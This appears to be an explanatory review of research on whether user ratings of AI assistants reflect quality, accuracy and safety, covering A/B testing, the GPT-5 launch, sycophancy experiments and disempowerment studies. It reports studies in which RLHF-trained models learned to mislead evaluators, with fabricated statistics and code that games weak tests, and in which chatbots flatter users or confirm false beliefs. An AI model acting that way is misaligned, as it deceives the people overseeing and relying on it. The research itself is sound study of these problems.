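- Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, let 173 people choose between a model with five stars for performance and a more energy-efficient one with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. Median satisfaction was 6.00 among those who chose five stars and 5.33 among those who chose three. Because people chose for themselves, the two groups may have differed in other ways.
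- In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of personalised health messages, participants changed their preferences among messages after learning how a computer had produced each one.
- *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) found only a weak link in AI-assisted search. The correlation between satisfaction with a session and the share of prompts whose answers exceeded expectations was 0.17.
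- *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found no effect on ratings. People expected to do better at a pointing task when they thought AI was helping, but their ratings afterwards were no different.

One possible reason for the last result is that people can see whether they hit a target. Expectations can more easily affect judgments of whether an acronym is funny or a chatbot is trustworthy. Morabito and colleagues found the largest effects on behaviour in the acronym task, but that task always came last, so the order may also explain the result.

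### Why ratings move between releases

An operator can't apply a standard correction for expectations, because even the direction of their effect on ratings varies. Expectations also keep changing. Users form them from advertising and a model's name before writing a prompt, and from earlier versions and competitors' products. They then adjust them as they get used to what an assistant can do.

The two versions from the start of this section show what familiarity alone could do. Suppose that users close half of the gap between expected and actual quality each month, and that *b* is still 1:

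| Satisfaction | At release | After one month | After two months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, quality 0.80, initial expectation 0.70 | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.800 |
| Newer version, quality 0.85, initial expectation 0.90 | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.838 | 0.850 |

The older version scores higher than the newer one when each is rated in its launch week, but lower when each is rated after two months, although neither version changes in that time. A company that compares the newer version's launch-week score with the older version's settled score would see 0.80 for both and conclude that the newer version is no better.

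Morabito and colleagues suggest hiding the model's identity or asking users, when they give a rating, what they had expected. Jin and colleagues hid it in *ThoughtTrace*, where participants didn't know which of 20 models they were using. Hiding the name keeps a model's reputation from affecting the rating as long as users don't recognise its style, but it can't remove the effect of what they expect of AI in general.

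### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users complained that the new model's answers were short and cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

High expectations could account for some of the anger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared using GPT-5 to talking to an expert with a PhD, and the name suggested a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If this were the main cause, complaints should have been most common among people who had followed the publicity, and faded as they adjusted. The same people should have liked GPT-5 better in a comparison that hid the names.

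Attachment is a different explanation. Altman acknowledged that some people had become strongly attached to particular models. Someone who used GPT-4o for company might miss it even if GPT-5 answered every question better. Some users may also have missed the flattery, which OpenAI had tried to reduce in GPT-5 after withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o that April.

Some users also lost something that worked. According to Altman, the component that chose a model for each question failed for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. People who had built routines around the older models had to rebuild them without warning. Running the same tasks on both systems should reveal such losses, whatever users expected or felt.

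The public reaction doesn't show how much each cause contributed. It came from people who chose to complain, and OpenAI repaired the fault and restored GPT-4o within days of each other, so the timing of any recovery doesn't separate the explanations. An operator can't tell from a fall in satisfaction alone whether the system lost function, which would need a repair, or users' expectations were inflated, which might need only more careful advertising.

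### What an A/B test removes and what it leaves

Random assignment solves part of this problem. The two groups in an A/B test start with the same expectations, habits and attachments on average, so these can't explain a difference on the first day. In the simple model, the difference in satisfaction between the new and old versions is

$$(1+b)(q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}) - b\,(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})$$

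where each *E* is what that group expects at the time. At the start the second term is zero. Suppose everyone is used to a quality of 0.80, and half of them silently receive a version with a quality of 0.85. With *b* at 1, the new version scores 0.90 and the old one 0.80. The test picks the better version, but once users are accustomed to the improvement, the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05. Engineers call this early excess a novelty effect. A test that lasts a week could overstate the lasting gain by a factor of two.

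Habits can work against the new version, because everyone in the test has learned to write prompts that suit the old one. If their usual prompts get a quality of only 0.78 from the new version at first, it scores 0.76 and loses, even if its quality would reach 0.85 once they had learned to use it. Randomisation balances these habits between the groups, but the habits still suit the old version better.

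Users' expectations of the two versions can also diverge during the test. If the company calls the new version its flagship and users come to expect 0.95, their satisfaction with it falls to 0.75. If users of the old version read about the new one and begin to expect 0.90, their satisfaction falls to 0.70 and the new version looks better by comparison. Assimilation could reverse either effect.

An operator can check for some of these effects by plotting the difference between the groups against the number of days each user has had the new version. A gap that shrinks suggests a novelty effect, and one that starts negative and then rises suggests that users are adapting. Testing only new users removes the effect of habits formed on the old version, though new users may want different things from established ones. Keeping a small group on the old version for several months shows whether a gain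 lasts. A test that swaps models without telling users would still miss much of what happened in August 2025, because its users wouldn't know that the company had taken away a model they knew by name.

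## Do ratings follow accuracy?

User ratings reflect accuracy only when users find out whether an answer is right before they rate it. This would be true even if every user rated every answer and none had seen any advertising. A developer who asks for a script and runs it often learns within seconds that it crashes. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together, whether a clause in a lease is enforceable or why a medieval siege failed usually has no quick way to check. Some of these users discover a mistake months later, when nobody is asking for a rating, and many never do.

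A simple model shows how much depends on checking. Let *a* be the share of answers that are accurate, *c* the share that users successfully check before rating, and *s* the chance that they approve an answer they haven't checked, going only by how it looks. Suppose that users approve what they know to be right, reject what they know to be wrong, and find unchecked answers equally convincing whether right or wrong. Then

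$$\text{approval rate} = c\,a + (1-c)\,s$$

A 10-point rise in accuracy raises approval by 9 points when users check 90% of answers, but by only 1 point when they check 10%. Suppose a new version is less accurate than the old one (75% against 80%) but more convincing, so that users approve 85% of unchecked answers instead of 70%.

| Share of answers that users check | Approval of the old version | Approval of the new version |
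|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 76% |
| 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 10% | 71% | 84% |

In this example, ratings favour the more accurate version only if users check more than three quarters of the answers.

### Wrong answers under time pressure

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people approve wrong answers when they have a few minutes to check. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. An evaluator with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which option was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on tests they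 wrote themselves. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

The evaluators were probably more careful than most users because they earned more when their judgments were correct. They were 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 10 students who judged programs. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected judgments of answers from a model before and after RLHF, without telling evaluators which version they were seeing.

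The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two models' answers to a prompt. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how evaluators tested programs. People in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

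| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | Mistaken judgments, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

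Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the readers in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. The wrong answers had become harder to catch. The reading model made up statistics that evaluators found persuasive, and its arguments were no longer self-contradictory. Incorrect programs became harder to read and sometimes passed every test the evaluator wrote, whereas incorrect programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test. The evaluators had not become careless, since readers used the full three minutes for both versions and the evaluators of programs spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

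### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to be accurate. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the options and the argument, without the passage. Under those conditions, a model could hardly raise its score except by sounding more plausible.

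Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, but with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. They then shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, while keeping the newer model and prompt. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the reward hacking also depended on the older model or its prompt.

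These findings seriously weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They don't disprove it, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two settings. In the programming task, the code had a milder fault that cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions.

The criticism weakens the evidence about the evaluators less, because they had the passage whatever the model had seen. Even before the models went through RLHF, evaluators approved 41% to 47% of the wrong reading answers and 30% of the wrong programs. Those rates may be higher than usual, since they cover only questions that both versions got wrong, and the models were small and are now several generations old. But the evaluators had three minutes with the source text, which is more checking than most chatbot answers receive.

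*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found, in a different RLHF experiment, that ratings and misleading language can rise together. After training, the share of answers that received the top rating rose markedly, to more than 80%. In a test set about marketplace products, the trained model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague hedging and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Paltering complicates any comparison of ratings with accuracy, because a fact-checker could approve every sentence of an answer that leaves the user with a false belief.

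### What makes an answer convincing

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each judged 40 language-model answers to academic multiple-choice questions or trivia. They read the model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they would put more confidence in the correct one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities for their answers would favor the correct one 75% to 78% of the time, but users don't normally see those probabilities.

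The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version 34, and a third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were least confident in answers with no explanation and most confident in those with long ones. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as their success rate on the same measure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

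Participants put less confidence in an answer that began "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where this wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that expresses uncertainty could therefore make ratings more informative, though users would probably give its uncertain answers lower ratings. Participants judged answers almost entirely by how they appeared, since few had expert knowledge and those answering trivia questions were told not to look anything up.

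*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings for overall quality than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Asking for a separate accuracy score, so that polish couldn't make up for errors, improved the judgments of language models but made no significant difference to those of crowd workers. This may be because the workers couldn't tell which statements were false, and a separate score didn't give them a way to check.

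### Trust in inaccurate medical advice

With medical questions, the stakes are high and the reader can't verify much of the answer. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 44% of them as low in accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people with no medical training each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

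| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Complete and satisfactory (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers did slightly worse than the high-accuracy ones on every measure, so the ratings contained a little information about accuracy. In the model at the start of this section, judgments of 95% and 87% would result if people successfully checked 8% of the answers and approved about 95% of the rest. If 44% of a health service's answers were low-accuracy, as in this study, replacing them all with high-accuracy ones would raise its approval rate by only about 3.5 percentage points.

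The doctors' writing probably lowered their ratings. Participants found their replies harder to understand (3.97 out of 5, against 4.48 for the low-accuracy AI answers), and some of the doctors' replies printed in the paper are terse or garbled. The differences between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' replies weren't statistically significant.

Some answers classed as low in accuracy may have been better than their grades, because physicians marked AI answers down when they knew an AI had written them. A separate group who didn't know the source rated AI and doctors' answers about equally. The "low accuracy" class also included answers that most of the physicians had marked as "maybe" accurate. The participants were only imagining themselves as patients. Someone with the condition might notice that an answer didn't fit their symptoms, or might be too worried to look for flaws. Shekar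 and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to newer models, but they tested only GPT-3.

### Length and tone on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena offers evidence on a much larger scale, because it ranks models by visitors' votes. The ranking gives each model a score *r*, using the same formula as a reward model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site added terms for style. With length alone, the formula becomes

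$$P(\text{voters prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma z)}}$$

where *z* is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, put on a standard scale, and *γ* is the weight that best fits the votes. If voters tend to choose longer answers, *γ* absorbs that tendency and *r* reflects the model's other qualities.

When length and formatting were included together, length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text each had weights of 0.031 or less. Between two models with equal scores, a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

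These changes don't show that voters had been choosing inaccurate answers, because nobody graded the answers for correctness. An answer may also be longer because it explains more or works through the problem, in which case the adjustment would unfairly penalise thorough models. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that randomised trials would be needed to separate the effects.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure doesn't adjust for length or for which models wrote the answers. After adjusting for both, tone still had an effect, though a much smaller one than length, and emojis had almost none. According to its data description, Arena now publishes four of its leaderboards both with and without style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes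 a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load, which can influence votes even when the text is the same.

### Errors that look like correct answers

Users who can't check an answer might still protect themselves if wrong answers looked different from right ones. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested whether they do, using a small language model that Apple supplies to app developers and that runs on the user's device. They collected 3,019 short answers for which the model claimed at least 80% confidence. Only 858 were correct. They then measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, and trained a classifier to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

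Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the classifier would rank the correct one higher about 55% of the time, and a more flexible classifier managed 57%. The model's stated confidence was useless because it averaged almost 99%. The paper claims that the errors of Apple's model were harder to detect than those of the three other small models tested, but its figures put Google's Gemma slightly lower, at 54%. The other two were at 59% and 64%, so the problem is not limited to Apple's model, though its severity varies.

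The researchers did find a useful signal in whether repeated replies agreed. They asked the model the same question five times and withheld the answer when the replies disagreed. This raised accuracy on factual questions from 43% to 83%, but only 28% of the questions then received an answer. In ordinary use, someone who sees a single reply can't make this comparison.

Pandey and colleagues tested whether the visible features of answers contained a clue to errors. Their audit involved no users, so it didn't test whether people would rate the errors highly. A user who knows the subject could recognise a false statement that measures of length or readability would miss. But the audit suggests that looking harder at the answer won't help a user who doesn't know the subject, so that user's rating would have little connection with accuracy.

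### When developers judge their own speed

Even users who can check an AI's answer sometimes misjudge how much it helped them. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned 246 of their tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

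These developers could run their code, so they had good evidence of whether it worked. To know whether AI had saved time, each would have needed to do the same task again without it. Users who are surveyed about how much time a tool saves them are therefore estimating a difference they never observe.

The original trial measured the slowdown with AI tools from early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported that returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers kept tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the true gain may have been larger. Given these later results, the 2025 trial is not evidence that AI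 slows programmers down today, but the results don't show that developers have become better at estimating the effect.

### Where a bad rating is informative

Ratings are more useful when evaluators can see failures. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators who could run programs approved a smaller share of wrong answers than those who had to search a long passage. The programming evaluators also had more time and relevant training, so running the code may not explain the whole difference. Their judgments correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easiest tests and at 0.49 with whether it was fully correct. Evaluators' judgments correlated with one another at 0.63. So the judgments followed correctness to a useful degree, but they more closely followed whether a program would pass a quick test.

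A thumbs-down may be better evidence than a thumbs-up for this reason. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It gives no figures, and "something" could include a refusal or an irritating tone as well as a factual error. But the claim is plausible, and it can be true even when ratings miss most errors. Suppose users rate 1,000 answers, of which 800 are accurate. They successfully check 30% of them, and approve 95% of the rest:

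| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| 800 accurate answers | 772 | 28 |
| 200 inaccurate answers | 133 | 67 |

About 71% of thumbs-down ratings go to inaccurate answers, so an engineer who reads those conversations will find plenty of real faults. But two thirds of inaccurate answers get a thumbs-up. If the company fixes everything its users complained about, the remaining errors will be mostly ones that users can't detect.

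These numbers are hard to estimate for a real product. Measuring them would require both user ratings and expert grades of the same answers, and published comparisons of that kind seem rare. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a real product that comes close, but its quality figure probably came from a statistical correction, so it isn't an independent check. The experiments with paid evaluators are an uncertain guide because real users may check answers more or less carefully. A patient has more reason than a paid participant to check the dose of a medicine, but ordinary users aren't paid to spend ten minutes testing a program before they click thumbs-up.

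## Do ratings follow safety?

Ratings would be slow to reveal a rise in severe harm even if every harmed user complained. Suppose severe harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations with the old version of an assistant and in 2 of every 1,000 with the new one. Every harmed user gives a thumbs-down, and 80% of the others give a thumbs-up. The positivity rate then falls from 79.92% to 79.84%, a drop of only 0.08 percentage points, even though severe harm has doubled.

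An A/B test needs a huge number of ratings to detect a difference that small. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the two positivity rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each version needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

ratings, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. That is about 3.9 million ratings per version, or about 390 million conversations per version if users rate 1% of them. Most of the difficulty comes from the unharmed users who dislike an answer for other reasons. Random variation in their votes hides the few extra votes from harmed users. A reviewer who could recognise severe harm in any transcript would need to read only about 23,500 conversations per version to detect the same doubling.

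A small improvement in something other than safety can hide a much larger rise in harm. If the new version is faster and 81% of unharmed users approve of it, up from 80% for the old version, the two versions' positivity rates will match even if severe harm has risen from 1 to 13 conversations in 1,000.

The example also assumes, generously, that every harmed user votes thumbs-down. Let *h* be the share of conversations with severe harm, *g* the approval rate among unharmed users and *a* the approval rate among harmed ones. Then

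$$\text{positivity rate} = (1-h)\,g + h\,a \qquad \text{change when harm rises by } \Delta h = \Delta h\,(a - g)$$

With *g* at 80%, the same doubling of harm has these effects:

| Harmed users who approve | Change in positivity rate | Ratings needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.08 points | 3.9 million |
| 60% | −0.02 points | 63 million |
| 80% | none | no number is enough |
| 90% | +0.01 points | 250 million, to show that users prefer the more harmful version |

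Ratings contain information about harm only if harmed users approve at a different rate from other users. Lower ratings indicate more harm only if harmed users approve less often, and for some kinds of harm they seem to approve more often.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* compares ratings of Claude with signs of what its researchers call disempowerment. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows whether this has happened, so the researchers looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to it:

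- **Reality distortion potential:** Claude could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner's behaviour is "toxic".
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

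To find out how common this is, the researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". According to Anthropic's summary, severe reality distortion potential occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, value judgment distortion in 1 in 2,100 and action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development. Since software made up about 40% of use, an average over all ratings would be a poor guide to the conversations where the risk was greatest.

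The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential were more likely to get a positive rating than rated conversations overall. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subject areas, so the result can't be explained just by people who discuss relationships rating more generously than programmers do.

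The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. Some users had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. The positivity rate for their conversations was still above baseline. It was well below baseline when users showed signs of having adopted a value judgment or taken an action that didn't reflect their own values. Some of these users told Claude "I should have listened to my own intuition" after sending a message it had drafted.

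This drop partly reflects how the researchers identified such cases. They often relied on expressions of regret, and someone who has just blamed Claude for a ruined relationship is likely to vote thumbs-down. Users who regretted a message but never told Claude aren't in this group. The ratings do suggest that users rate conversations lower once they recognise harm, but people who have come to believe something false usually don't know they have been harmed.

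An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how a false belief can grow without the user noticing. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule for sequences of numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even. An ordinary chatbot tended to give them examples that fitted their current guess. Someone who suspected that the numbers had to rise by two would see more sequences that did, and become surer of a rule that was too narrow. Only 5.9% of these participants found the true rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. Every example the chatbot gave could be correct, so users had no obvious reason to give it a bad rating.

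In more serious cases, the chatbot may also make the false belief flattering to the user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot told a user that their idea could become "multibillion-dollar IP".

### How far the rating results can be trusted

The results from Claude depend on a model's grading of the conversations. Its grades were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case graded as mild would still count as agreement.

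Each rating also applied to a whole conversation. A user who got 50 useful answers and one harmful one might reasonably give a thumbs-up. Many of the flagged conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who stay that long may like the assistant regardless of what it says about their partner. Testing whether users preferred the harmful answer would have required showing similar users a more careful one and comparing the ratings.

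The people giving ratings may have changed as well. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. This may be because better models gave people fewer basic failures to report, so personal conversations made up more of the sample. If later raters were also more generous, comparing all flagged conversations with the average for the whole year would overstate how well liked the flagged ones were.

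These are good reasons not to conclude that users want to be disempowered. The researchers also make a weaker argument, which holds up better. If users had noticed these features and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower, but they weren't lower in any of the three categories.

### Whether a reward model corrects the ratings

The same researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favoured disempowering answers. They had a model write 3,600 conversations in which such an answer was possible, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers used it to pick the highest-scoring answer from samples of increasing size, up to all 32.

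The share of disempowering answers among those selected using the reward model changed little as the samples grew. Selecting from a larger sample favours high-scoring answers more strongly, so the share should have fallen if the reward model penalised disempowerment and risen if it rewarded it.

This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, perhaps because the reward model had also learned to reward honesty and harmlessness. But a reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes disempowerment can't be relied on to reduce it. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, sometimes giving different verdicts to answers with no apparent difference, or to identical advice because one version added "but you know best".

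### Experiments with flattering advice

Experiments can separate the effect of an answer from the kind of person who receives it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had judged that the poster was. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

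In two experiments, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows the effect of the approving version, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict | Quality of response | Would use again |
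|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Telling people that the adviser was an AI made them trust it less but didn't weaken its effect on their judgment.

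If making people less willing to apologise after wronging someone counts as harm, ratings fail the ranking test here. A company that compared these two versions by perceived quality or intention to return would release the harmful one. The flattering GPT-4o update also did well in its A/B test.

It is less certain that the live chats did harm. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues explained that they had deliberately asked participants for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. Nobody heard the other side of these conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

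The experiments also had no neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared only approval with disapproval. The difference in ratings could therefore mean that participants enjoyed being flattered or that they resented being told off. The difference in willingness to apologise could likewise come from either the approval or the disapproval.

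### Comparisons with neutral advice and no advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Cheng and Lee co-wrote the paper, so it isn't a fully independent replication. In one experiment, 500 people briefly tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

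In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, participants found conversations with a sycophantic AI more helpful than those with a neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people. Social satisfaction was planned only as an exploratory measure, so this result needs repeating.

In a separate test with 1,099 people, they checked whether one conversation about a conflict would turn users against the other person. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one didn't make people blame the other person more or consider their perspective less. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot encouraging people to apologise. But blame and willingness to apologise are different outcomes, so this test doesn't settle the question.

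Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found results that point the other way. They gave 1,510 people decisions such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The standard chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. But it also told people things they hadn't considered, and the conversations moved them away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Answers to questions with a correct solution became slightly more accurate.

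An even more sycophantic version of the chatbot lost most of this moderating effect, and people found it less useful and enjoyable. Ratings were therefore higher for the version that did more to make people reconsider. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people further towards their initial leanings.

The findings may differ because the tasks did. Someone who is upset with a friend may experience agreement as being understood, whereas someone working out a tax bill wants the right number. The chatbots also differed in how sycophantic they were. The more sycophantic one in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment went well beyond current products, while the one Cheng and colleagues used in live chats approved of users' actions about as often as leading products did. Ratings could rise with flattery up to a point and then fall once it becomes too obvious.

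*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found a third pattern. Sycophantic chatbots misled novices as they solved problems, but most participants couldn't tell the sycophantic chatbot from the other one and gave both similarly high ratings. One participant was too absorbed in the task to notice. But people can recognise sycophancy when asked about it directly, rather than for a general thumbs up or down. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' ratings on a sycophancy questionnaire clearly separated highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones.

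### Harms that a rating cannot contain

Some harm falls on people who never see the conversation, like the families in the landlord example. In the disputes that Cheng and colleagues studied, it fell on the person who didn't get an apology. *Who's in Charge?* found that potential reality distortion was most often about what another person thought or felt. Claude, hearing only one side of the story, sometimes declared an absent partner a narcissist. The user might feel relieved and give the response a thumbs-up.

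Other harms appear later. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a company that collected a rating after each session would have seen the sycophantic AI get the best ratings throughout. The researchers found the lower satisfaction with other people only because they asked about the rest of participants' lives.

Users may also ask for the harmful response. Liu and colleagues saw users praise models for going along with improper requests, and a model that properly refuses may get a thumbs-down. *Who's in Charge?* provides little evidence about such cases because it screened out conversations in which users showed malicious intent. Even in the remaining conversations, users usually asked for the kind of response they received, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?"

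Unrecognised harm makes the sample-size problem far worse. Suppose only one in ten harmed users knows about the harm when rating, and the other nine approve as often as unharmed users. Doubling severe harm from 1 to 2 conversations in 1,000 would then lower the positivity rate by 0.008 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 390 million ratings per version, or 39 billion conversations if users rate 1% of them.

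### When users want comfort or someone else's judgment

Users may have good reasons for liking answers that researchers class as sycophantic or disempowering. Someone whose mother has just died may want comfort more than a balanced assessment of whether they visited her enough. A person with little time or confidence may be happy to let an assistant write a difficult email. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and that its rating results could reflect a lasting human desire to do so. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users worried that constant validation would reinforce bad decisions, while others valued it as emotional support.

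Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related objection to the *Science* paper in a letter to the journal, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng agreed that training on user preferences predictably produces sycophancy but questioned the comparison with human judgments. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's points that people flatter one another too, and that reducing sycophancy could make an assistant seem less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues replied that no single human standard fits every role people give an AI. They had used uninvolved outsiders' judgments because many people treat AI as a neutral source, and judgments from paid online workers gave similar results.

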